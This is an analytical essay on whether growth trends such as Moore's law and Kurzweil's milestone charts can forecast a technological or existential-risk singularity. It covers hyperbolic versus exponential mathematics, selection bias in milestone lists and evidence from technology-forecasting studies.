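# Can exponential trends forecast existential risk? The limits of singularity arguments

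## The claim, and the kinds of growth it depends on

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) treated such risks as a recently emerging category. "Technological singularity" is an older and looser phrase for a supposed future point at which technology changes too fast for humans to follow or predict. Computing power and the pace of great inventions have grown faster and faster, and people who expect a singularity often argue for it by extending one of these curves.

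Some writers suggest that if technology accelerates, and most existential risks come from technology, then the risks may accelerate too, until people can no longer keep up with them. Whether a historical trend can support such a forecast depends first on the kind of growth, because only some kinds point to a particular date.

One early statement of the idea is a blog post of about 850 words, *An Existential Risk Singularity?* (2009). The post is unsigned, but it is almost certainly by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who has written several books on human extinction. The blog's profile page, *Curriculum Vitae* (2008), gives the name Philippe Verdoux, and Torres lists as their own the journal papers published under that name, such as *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009).

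The post defines an existential risk singularity as the future point at which existential risks come into being faster than humans can comprehend, mitigate and control them. With one premise added that the post leaves unstated, the argument runs:

1. Many technologies have improved at an accelerating rate. The post's examples are Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip) and a chart of milestones in evolution and invention by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.
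2. The acceleration will continue to a point, which Kurzweil puts at about 2045, where no human can comprehend the rate of change.
3. Nearly all existential risks come from technology, and mostly from "dual use" technology, which people can turn to good or harmful ends.
4. So the number of existential risks, and the probability of a catastrophe, rise as technology advances.
5. The human capacity to comprehend and control risks does not rise as fast.
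6. So at some date the creation of risks overtakes that capacity.

The post comes closest to step 5, the added premise, in an aside that calls the prospect another reason to develop "posthumans", successors with greater capacities than ours. It is fairly careful about step 4. It counts about 23 risks, compared with a handful before 1945, and concedes that its sketched curve of their probability may not be exponential. It also concludes only tentatively that it "appears reasonable to postulate" a singularity of this kind. But it supports that conclusion by claiming that technologies develop at an exponential or even "exponentially exponential" rate, which can be checked against the mathematics.

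The phrase "existential risk singularity" seems to have had little later use. A later post on the same blog, *Blue Skies and Existential Risks* (2010), repeats the count of risks but doesn't use the phrase. The idea still circulates under the shorter name "Singularity", which Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* (2026) uses for the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself faster than humans can understand or control.

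### Three meanings of "singularity"

That last definition combines a claim about machines with one about human understanding. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term and notes that many writers combine several. Three of the nine meanings matter for the argument above.

In mathematics, a formula has a singularity where its value goes to infinity, as 1/(40 − t) does at t = 40. Sandberg includes "infinite progress" in his list but comments that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, as though everyone who used it were predicting an infinite quantity.

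In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, a proposed cause of rapid change. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good's passage gives no growth curve or date. The improvement might keep accelerating, or each round might add less than the last until progress stalls.

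The third meaning is a limit to prediction, which Sandberg traces to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In this sense, change becomes so rapid, or the new minds so superior, that nobody can work out from present knowledge what comes next. This does not require anything to become infinite. The 2009 post uses this meaning, since its definition of the singularity refers to an "event horizon" beyond which current humans cannot see.

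Very little of the argument needs the mathematical meaning of "singularity". Step 1 needs only a rising trend. Step 2 needs a limit to prediction as its end point and a cause that keeps the trend going until then. An intelligence explosion would be one such cause, but the post mentions strong AI only in passing. Steps 3 and 4 need a reason to think that more technology means more risk, and some idea of how much more, but they don't need a singularity of any kind. Steps 5 and 6 need a limit to comprehension, which is close to Vinge's meaning, and a comparison between two rates.

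A crossing like the one in step 6 does not require acceleration. In Sandberg's example, machine intelligence starts far below the human level and grows linearly while human intelligence stays constant, so it eventually passes the human level. Accelerating growth might make the crossing happen early, and a mathematical singularity would make its date nearly independent of how high the human level is. Whether the trends in step 1 have either effect depends on their growth law.

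### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Write x for the growing quantity and dx/dt for the speed at which it grows, in units per year. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate:

dx/dt = a·x, which gives x(t) = x₀·e^(at)

Here x₀ is the starting value and a is the growth rate. The doubling time is constant, at (ln 2)/a, or about 0.69/a. A sum that grows at 3.5% a year doubles about every 20 years, whether it is a thousand pounds or a billion. If you plot the logarithm of an exponential quantity against time, you get a straight line.

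Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/K)

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is practically exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still 99% of its original value. The quantity adds the most per year at half the ceiling, the inflection point of the S-curve, after which growth slows and x levels off towards K. Sandberg suggests that knowledge could behave this way if the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, so that discovery gets harder as fewer remain to be found. In that case "the singularity" would be the inflection point, when acceleration ends. Sandberg lists the technology forecaster Theodore Modis among those who use the word in that sense. The 2009 post also cites Modis, but next to Kurzweil's chart, as a further reference on continual acceleration.

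In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity grows. The simplest case makes the percentage rate proportional to x:

dx/dt = a·x², which gives x(t) = 1/(1/x₀ − a·t)

The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·x₀), where x becomes infinite. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, recommends plotting the reciprocal, 1/x, because it falls along a straight line for this kind of growth. On an ordinary chart, a hyperbola looks like a long stagnation followed by a sudden take-off, and historians may look for an event that caused the take-off. The straight line on the reciprocal plot shows that one unchanging process produced both parts. Nielsen also objects to describing such growth by a single doubling time, because the doubling time is different at every point on the curve.

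Economists usually describe these cases with one equation, dx/dt = a·x^φ, and both Sandberg and Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, start from it. x grows linearly when φ = 0, as the square of time when φ = ½, exponentially when φ = 1, and hyperbolically when φ is above 1. The equation doesn't cover logistic growth, because no single power of x produces a ceiling.

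### Deriving the singular date

To see how much depends on the exponent, write φ as 1 + k, so that k measures the excess over exponential growth:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+k)

For k above zero, move everything containing x to one side and integrate from the starting value x₀. The result is

x(t) = (x₀^(−k) − a·k·t)^(−1/k)

The expression in the bracket falls at a constant rate. It reaches zero at t = 1/(a·k·x₀^k), the singular date, when x is infinite.

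There is a more intuitive route through doubling times. The time the quantity takes to go from any level x to 2x works out as

T(x) = x^(−k)·(1 − 2^(−k))/(a·k)

Replace x by 2x and the result shrinks by a factor of 2^(−k). So each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before. If the first takes T₁ years, all the later ones together with it take

T₁·(1 + 2^(−k) + 2^(−2k) + …) = T₁/(1 − 2^(−k))

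The doubling times form an infinite series with a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into a limited number of years, just as infinitely many ever-shorter steps can fit into a finite walk.

Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years.

| k | First four doublings (years) | Time to the singular date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 20, 14.1, 10, 7.1 | about 68 years |
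| 0.1 | 20, 18.7, 17.4, 16.2 | about 299 years |
| 0.01 | 20, 19.9, 19.7, 19.6 | about 2,900 years |
| 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | none |

The last row shows exponential growth. Each doubling takes as long as the first, so the series adds 20 each time and the sum has no limit.

The lower rows show why it is hard to read a date off a chart. After 40 years, the exponential has multiplied the quantity by 4 and the curve with k = 0.1 has multiplied it by about 4.2. Ordinary measurement error could easily hide that five per cent gap, even though the curve with k = 0.1 goes to infinity in the 299th year and the exponential always stays finite.

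### Growth that accelerates without a singular date

An exponential curve has no special date. On an ordinary chart it seems to run flat and then turn sharply upward at a "knee", but the knee's position depends on the scale of the chart. If the quantity that doubles every 20 years is plotted over 200 years, with the vertical axis ending at the final value, the curve reaches only a thirty-second of its full height by the halfway point. The last 20 years supply half of the total rise, so the knee appears near the right-hand edge. If the chart covers 300 years instead, the whole of the earlier curve fits in the bottom thirty-second, and the knee appears a century later. The knee moves because shifting an exponential in time has the same effect as changing its vertical scale. Rescaling the vertical axis does not move a hyperbola's singular date, because the reciprocal still reaches zero at the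 same time.

The 2009 post's "exponentially exponential" growth is a stronger claim than exponential growth, but it still doesn't produce an infinite value at a finite date. In a double exponential, the exponent itself grows exponentially. If a quantity starts at 2 and its exponent (as a power of 2) doubles every 20 years, the quantity passes through 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 at 20-year intervals and exceeds four billion after a century. The quantity's first four doublings take 20, 11.7, 8.3 and 6.4 years. The doubling times tend towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to converge, so the quantity is finite on any given date.

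Ord gives a general test for whether a growth curve has a singular date, meaning a finite time at which it reaches infinity. If the speed of growth depends on the current level, so that dx/dt = f(x), then the quantity takes time dx/f(x) to climb each small step dx. The curve has a singular date only if the sum of these times stays finite as x goes to infinity. For exponential growth the running total is proportional to ln x, and for the double exponential (f(x) = x·ln x) it is ln(ln x). Both totals increase without limit, though the second does so extremely slowly, so neither curve has a singular date.

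Ord admits that only a narrow range of smooth equations of this kind produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singular date. The range is much wider when feedback happens in rounds, as real feedback does. An AI system that helps to design its successor has to finish the job before the successor can start on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so no singular date is possible, however large the gains per round. A singularity requires both that the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and that the gains, which may be small, add up without limit.

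Ord retells an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, who in 1985 described a process that meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers take over the work behind Moore's law, and each doubling of computer speed also doubles the researchers' speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. But building the chips also takes time. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects that once they reach a minimum, growth will become exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, until it reaches some limit and levels off.

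Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is superexponential but not hyperbolic, because the measure would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. Ord also argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, no finite stretch of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on how the curve behaves at arbitrarily high levels.

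Whether progress counts as exponential can depend on the units. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating scale. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Switching to logarithms does not change the date of a singularity, because if x goes to infinity at some date, so does ln x.

### What an infinite value can mean

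A finite world cannot contain infinitely many physical things, so a formula that gives an infinite number of people, computations or dangerous technologies on a certain date must stop holding before then. Kurzweil accepts this. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred the double exponential partly because it avoids a vertical asymptote, and that he found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

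Exponential growth in physical resources also has to end, though later. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds. But such limits can be very distant. He cites a physical bound of about 10⁴³ bits on the information that a one-kilogram, one-metre object can hold, which allows some 143 doublings from a single bit. The existence of a limit is therefore almost no evidence about whether growth will slow this century.

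Measures that are really ratios are an exception. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. If a machine's failure rate falls to zero, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, though the only change is that the machine now works every time. Such a measure can therefore reach its singular date without anything infinite or even very dramatic happening.

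A hyperbolic model can still be useful. Sandberg and Ord both defend such models as descriptions of a limited period, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-curve. A hyperbola might fit the data across many orders of magnitude, and predict them better than any equally simple model, before it fails. In that case, something outside the model must interrupt the growth by the singular date. The formula does not specify what that will be, so a shortage of resources is as consistent with it as a machine takeover.

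The growth law affects how much the 2009 argument's conclusion depends on step 5. Suppose human comprehension fails once technology reaches some fixed multiple of today's level, but nobody knows whether that multiple is 32 or 32,000. If the first doubling takes 20 years and k = 1, this thousandfold uncertainty moves the crossing by only about 15 months, because nearly all the growth happens at the very end. With the same first doubling, it moves the crossing by about 28 years on the double exponential that starts at 2, and by 200 years on a plain exponential. The post relies on the exponential and the double exponential, so its date has to come mostly from an estimate of how much change humans can comprehend, which it doesn't give.

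## Which past trends count as evidence

The first step of the 2009 argument, that technology has been accelerating, relies on two kinds of record. Kurzweil's chart lists events that somebody judged important, while Moore's law comes from counting the same thing every time. Someone compiling a list of milestones has much more freedom than someone recording a count or a price, and so is more likely to produce a pattern of acceleration by accident.

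### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plots about twenty events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic. The origin of life is at one end, two billion years before the first complex cells, and the personal computer is near the other, 14 years before the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration, first in biology and then in technology.

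The dates are well sourced. *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page on the book's website, cites papers in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals for the fossils and stone tools. But a good source for the date of the Cambrian explosion doesn't show whether the event belongs on the list, or whether another should come between it and the first reptiles.

Kurzweil admits that the selection reflects his own view, but argues that the line does not depend on which events he chose. A second chart overlays "fifteen different lists" of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. A third shows "canonical milestones", which Theodore Modis produced by merging similar events from those lists.

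Modis (2006) says in *The Singularity Myth* that the lists came from two of his own articles and were weaker evidence than the book suggests. He had collected fourteen lists. The biochemist Paul Boyer had given him one without dates, so Modis added the dates himself. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses. He had warned readers that these two lists were not independent, and he says the other twelve heavily influenced both. One of the lists was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the internet. Most of the others came from specialists in a single period, so the number of milestones in a period depends partly on which specialists Modis happened to find.

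The fifteenth list, from Modis's second article, was an average of thirteen of the others. Modis complains that Kurzweil counted it as another independent source. An average of existing lists is not independent evidence. In his book, Kurzweil calls the lists "different" rather than "independent", but he argues from their agreement that the trend doesn't depend on who chooses the events, and only independent lists could show that.

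Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, asks in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether Kurzweil is "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wants. Lanier says a pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and some failed Mars missions, and extrapolate to the end of space exploration. He doesn't think that would be a meaningful forecast, but he considers Kurzweil's method essentially the same. He also remembers a moral trend from his childhood. Someone in the 1960s could have plotted 1776, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the movements that followed, and predicted a singularity in about 1969.

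Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* (Edge, 2001) that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, but his examples are computing devices. He asks whether any calculator from about 1901 has better price-performance than the devices of 2001. That's a good answer about computing, because anyone can look up a machine's cost and speed. It doesn't help with milestones, because nobody can look up whether the invention of the wheel and the evolution of mammals each count as one event.

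### A straight line that always ends at the present

The chart has another problem, which would remain even if every date were right and every list independent. Suppose that a chronicler lists nine events, which happened 10⁹, 10⁸, 10⁷ and so on down to 10 years ago. The gap between the first two is 900 million years, or 0.9 times the age of the first. The next gap is 90 million years, which is again 0.9 times the age of the event that begins it. The same holds all the way down the list:

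gap = 0.9 × age, so log(gap) = log(age) + log(0.9)

On Kurzweil's axes, that is a perfectly straight line. If you extend it, the next events fall one year ago, then about five weeks ago, then about four days ago, with infinitely many piling up at the present. They pile up there because that is when the chronicler made the list, and a chronicler with the same habits in 1800 would have found the pile-up in 1800.

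The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the real chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. The technology writer Kevin Kelly adds, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

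Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He says a trend can be extended only on a chart with a linear time axis, and only after checking that nothing will halt the growth. He also says the milestone charts show only past acceleration. He is right about the extension, but this means the charts don't support a date such as 2045. As Modis notes, that date depends heavily on projections of computing power.

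Even the more modest claim, that the chart shows past acceleration, assumes that people list old and recent events by the same standard. Suppose instead that important events happen at a constant rate, and that the chance of an event making the list falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is its age. The expected number of listed events with ages between T and 10T is then

∫ (c/t) dt = c·ln 10

where t runs from T to 10T and c is a constant. T has dropped out, so the list will contain about as many events from the last 10 to 100 years as from the period between 100 million and a billion years ago. The gaps will be roughly proportional to age, and the chart will show an acceleration that never happened.

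In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis suspects something like this and thinks the fading of older events from collective memory could explain the whole pattern. He recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook as a milestone because it was just as important as the internet. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber presents his own list, on which history seems to converge around 2040. He then similarly suggests that memories and history books may give the same amount of space to exponentially longer stretches of time as they go further back.

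*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reprints 27 of the dates behind the canonical milestones, so they can be checked. They run from the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the internet and the human genome, five years before Modis's "present" of 2000. Of the 26 gaps between consecutive milestones, 25 are between a third and three-quarters of the earlier milestone's age, and the median is about half. The chronicler's list shows the same pattern, with a ratio of 0.9 instead of about 0.5.

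Korotayev draws a very different conclusion from these dates. He converts each gap into a rate (one divided by the gap), fits a hyperbola, and gets

rate = 2.054/(2029 − year)

with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. He is right that this is hyperbolic growth with a singular date, and that Kurzweil is wrong to call it exponential. But if gaps are about half of age, then rates are about 2 divided by age, so the memory effect alone would give almost the same formula, with a singular date close to the year in which the list was made. The high R² is not much help either. On logarithmic scales covering nine powers of ten, the gaps can stray from half of age by about a fifth, as they typically do, and R² will still be about 0.999. And the date of 2029 depends almost entirely on the last few entries, because moving it by 29 years changes the time remaining from the age of Greek democracy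 by only about one per cent.

Korotayev's best evidence is that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar series at almost the same time. Neither man knew of the other's work, and they used entirely different sources. This rules out the double counting that Modis complained about. It doesn't rule out a shared bias, because both sets of sources were written in roughly the same period.

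Lists of milestones made in earlier centuries could separate the two explanations. Korotayev's formula gives a pace of about one milestone every 110 years for 1800. If it is right, a well-read person in 1800 should have been able to name only about one great turning point from the previous two centuries. If memory explains the pattern, the milestones on that person's list would have become more frequent towards 1800. Schmidhuber imagines a list of this second kind in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. A historian in 1525 might have noted printing in Europe around 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps had kept halving, they would have reached zero in about 1540. Modis's list, made nearly five centuries later, merges printing, the New World and the scientific method into a single milestone.

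Schmidhuber's historian is imaginary, so this only illustrates the test. The memory effect is also compatible with real acceleration. There were no inventions a billion years ago, and technology clearly changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age. But the chart would look much the same whether the acceleration was large, small or absent, so it is very weak evidence of its size.

### A count in which innovation peaked long ago

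Other people's lists give the opposite result. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist working for the US Navy, compared a model in which technology grows exponentially without limit with one in which it approaches an economic limit. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) reports that the second model fits better. He estimated that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 and that technology had reached 85% of its limit by 2005, and he projected that it would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

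According to Reason (2005), he used a list of 7,200 significant innovations since the end of the Dark Ages, taken from a history of science and technology, and the number of US patents per person from 1790 to 1999. The patent rate peaked in 1915, fell by half by 1985, and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999.

The list has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, possibly with the bias reversed. Nobody yet knows which inventions of the past few decades will matter most, and a cautious historian may leave many of them out. The patent series is better, since officials recorded each patent when they granted it. But a patent isn't a fixed unit of innovation, and the decline depends on dividing by population. The United States had about 2.8 times as many people in 1999 as in 1915, so three-quarters of the 1915 rate per person still means about twice as many patents. Whether innovation slowed or sped up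 therefore depends on whether you count inventions per person or in total, and a forecast of new dangers would presumably need the total.

It is also hard to see how anyone could have checked in 2018 whether technology had reached 90% of its limit, because the only measure of the limit is the fitted curve.

Bigger datasets are now possible. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) collected innovations from all of human history using Wikipedia articles, and used language models to record when and where each took place. The list depends less on one person's taste, but it still depends on what Wikipedia's editors think deserves an article, and they may also favour recent innovations because they live in the present.

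### Measured series

Price records avoid much of this trouble. People recorded the price of a transistor or a kilogram of polyethylene at the time, in units that mean roughly the same from year to year, and later judgments of importance can't change the number of entries per decade. Researchers can also use price records to test a forecasting method by hiding the later prices, forecasting them from the earlier ones, and comparing the forecasts with the actual prices.

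In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well six proposed laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The data covered each technology's inflation-adjusted unit cost over 10 to 39 years. The laws included a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

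The two laws do about equally well because production of most of these technologies has itself grown exponentially, and under exponential growth they make the same prediction. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond and colleagues, 2017), a later test, found that when one law overestimates progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore little reason to trust a forecast.

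Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be. From 66 technologies, they kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each possible date in the past, they estimated the trend from the five preceding yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

Their simplest model treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with a trend:

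y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster who takes the average change over the last m years and extends it τ years ahead makes two kinds of error. New shocks accumulate over the τ years, which contributes K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimate of μ is also off, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies that mistake by τ, which contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

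expected squared log error ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

The exact formula has a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), because K must also be estimated. With 20 years of data, this adds only about 12% to the squared error.

When Farmer and Lafond compared the rule with the real forecasts, the errors grew with the horizon in the predicted way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. Adding one parameter for this tendency, with the same value for every technology, matched the errors at nearly all horizons up to 20 years. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit these errors, which makes the match slightly less impressive.

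The table uses 20 years of data and yearly shocks of about 20% (K = 0.2). An error factor of 3.5 means the true cost is 3.5 times higher or lower than the forecast. These are typical errors, and about a third of forecasts would miss by more.

| Years ahead | Error factor, simple rule | Error factor, corrected for related shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 9 | 20 |

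The last row is itself an extrapolation, since the tests stopped at 20 years.

K also varies widely, from 0.02 for milk to 0.15 for solar panels, 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies generally had larger shocks. This is a problem for singularity arguments, because they rely on the fastest trends.

This record also has a selection effect. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They judged improvement from each complete series, including the years they later tested their forecasts on, so the results describe only technologies that did go on improving overall. A forecaster who has to choose technologies in advance should expect to do worse, and could do much worse with one like coal, which after inflation cost about as much in the 2010s as in 1890.

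### What a good record can forecast

For technologies that are already improving, extrapolation has been more accurate than its reputation suggests, and sometimes more accurate than expert judgement. The best-known case is solar power. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra comparing actual solar installations with successive forecasts from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Each year, the forecasters expected growth in new installations to level off, but it continued. They were right that growth must slow eventually, but that was no reason to expect it to slow immediately.

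The post's cases were chosen to make this point, but it also mentions a counterexample. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. Lanier's example was the dinosaurs, which grew larger until they stopped. Kurzweil replied, in the same Edge exchange, that greater size may or may not help an animal, whereas better price-performance always helps a technology. This is a fair reason to expect continued demand for cheaper computing, but not to assume that engineers will always be able to supply it.

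For a trend whose causes nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests defaulting to Lindy's law, which predicts that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the post's version of the law, a 20-year-old trend has an even chance of lasting another 20 years and a one-in-three chance of lasting another 40. This is only a guess, and an engineer who knows the limits of ramjets can make a better one. But it gives a sceptic who expects a trend to end next year an estimate to argue against.

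Extrapolation can even produce dates, provided that they come with error bars. The natural log of transistor prices fell by about 0.5 a year, which amounts to a fall by a factor of about 22,000 over 20 years. With 20 years of data, the corrected rule gives a typical error of a factor of about 8 for a forecast that far ahead, equivalent to only about four years of progress. So someone could reasonably have forecast that transistors would reach a certain price in about 20 years, give or take four. Solar panel prices fell more slowly, and with 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

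None of this supports a singular date. In the model that passed these tests, the logarithm of cost changes by a finite amount each year, so cost never reaches zero and performance per dollar never becomes infinite. To get a singular date, a forecaster has to add a parameter for how quickly the growth rate itself is rising, like k in the equations for hyperbolic growth. Neither study tested such forecasts. The results for more complicated laws are discouraging. Nagy and colleagues had to drop one that combined time with total production, because it fitted past costs well but made large and erratic errors in predicting later ones.

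The blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* fitted hyperbolas with a shared singular date to several measures of AI progress. The best-fitting date was always the latest one the search allowed, because a hyperbola with a distant singular date is almost a straight line over the period of the data, and a straight line fitted well enough.

The long history of computing is a better candidate for faster-than-exponential growth. Farmer and Lafond cite two studies that found superexponential improvement over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. But a superexponential trend can stay finite on every date, as Kurzweil's double exponential does.

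## Estimating the curve and its date before growth has ended

While a trend is still rising, an exponential, an S-curve with a distant ceiling and a hyperbola can fit the data almost equally well, even though they diverge widely later. A forecaster needs very precise data, or data that cover a long stretch of the curve, to identify a ceiling or the date of a singularity.

### The gap between an S-curve and an exponential

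Take an S-curve with ceiling K, and write s for the share of the ceiling it has reached, so that s = x/K. Write E for the level that the matching exponential, which has the same early growth but no ceiling, would have reached by now. The logistic equation then gives

x = E·(1 − s), so (E − x)/E = s

The percentage by which an S-curve falls below the matching exponential is equal to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at 5% of the ceiling, the S-curve is 5% below the exponential. Typical yearly shocks to the cost of solar panels and transistors were at least three times that size and would easily hide the gap.

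The gap between the S-curve and the matching exponential is even harder to see in practice, because forecasters can't observe that exponential and have to fit one to the data. The fitted exponential grows slightly more slowly, which removes most of the gap. If the data cover five doublings and end at 5% of the ceiling, the best-fitting exponential grows about 1% more slowly than the original one (for example, 3.43% a year instead of 3.47%). The S-curve typically differs from the fitted exponential by about half a per cent, and by 1.6% at the last point.

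The forecaster has to estimate the ceiling and the inflection point from this small difference. Doubling times in the table are for the early, exponential part of the curve.

| Share of ceiling reached (equal to the shortfall) | Ceiling as a multiple of today's level | Doubling times until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 20 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.0 |
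| 50% | 2 | 0 |

A measured shortfall of 5%, give or take 5 percentage points, is compatible with any ceiling at least ten times today's level, and with no ceiling at all. The date of the inflection point is less sensitive, because doubling the ceiling delays it by only about one doubling time. But if each doubling takes 20 years, being at 1% rather than 10% of the ceiling still puts the inflection point almost 70 years later.

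### Modis's argument that exponentials are S-curves

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argues that every natural exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Biologists use the logistic law, which produces such a curve, to describe how a rabbit population grows to fill a fenced field, and Modis extends it to products, technologies and ideas.

Modis then estimates how much growth remains. At 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is 15% above the S-curve, and he thinks nobody could overlook a gap of that size. So a trend that still looks exponential has reached at most 13% of its ceiling. For the lower limit, *There Will Be No Singularity* compares growth to a tree seedling, which rabbits can eat until the tree reaches about 10% of its final height. Modis concludes that no process below 10% of its ceiling can have a very serious impact on society. A trend that is starting to look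 explosive today would therefore grow only by another factor of 7 to 10.

Both limits are doubtful. In Modis's own example of cumulative US oil production, an exponential fits about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when production had reached about 20% of the ceiling. The lower limit is even weaker, because a technology's impact depends on its absolute size, not on its share of an unknown ceiling. Modis anticipates this objection, saying that a cell in the seedling's root might find a few centimetres unimaginably large, but he dismisses that view as distorted. People who worry about existential risk are in much the same position as the cell, and they have good reason to care about absolute size.

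The estimated ceiling depends heavily on which years are fitted. Modis fits one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it levels off below 10 billion people. He fits another to the years 0 to 2000, and it levels off at 1.75 trillion. He gives the second ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75% either way, but even the low end of that range is more than 40 times the first ceiling. The error estimate assumes that the S-curve and the chosen period are right, and changing the period affects the ceiling much more than noise in the data does. Modis doesn't dismiss the larger number, since one calculation puts the Earth's carrying capacity at about a trillion people.

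Modis's fits to the "canonical milestones" have the same problem. A logistic fits the amount of change per milestone only slightly better than an exponential, but it puts the next milestone in 2033, while the exponential puts it in 2009, with four more by 2021. Modis noted in 2012 that there was no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone. That counts against the exponential, but it doesn't show that the logistic has the right ceiling.

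Some of Modis's other forecasts are now old enough to check, and the most successful is for AIDS. He fitted an S-curve to US data up to 1988, when some people feared for the survival of humanity, and the curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths. Later figures followed it until about 1995, after which better drugs brought deaths down. But AIDS already caused nearly 1% of American deaths in 1988, so growth was far enough towards the ceiling that such estimates should start to work.

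The forecasts for computing did worse. Modis wrote that US internet use had reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans now use the internet. He also uses a rule that product life cycles are longest in the middle of a long S-curve. Windows XP had lasted longer than any earlier version of Windows, and its successors were lasting about half as long, so he inferred that the technology was roughly 70 to 80% exhausted. Windows 10 then lasted more than six years before Windows 11 replaced it, longer than XP had.

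Under that rule, Modis also takes shrinking gaps between products as a sign that growth is ending. The more usual reading, which Kurzweil applies to innovations, is that shrinking gaps show acceleration.

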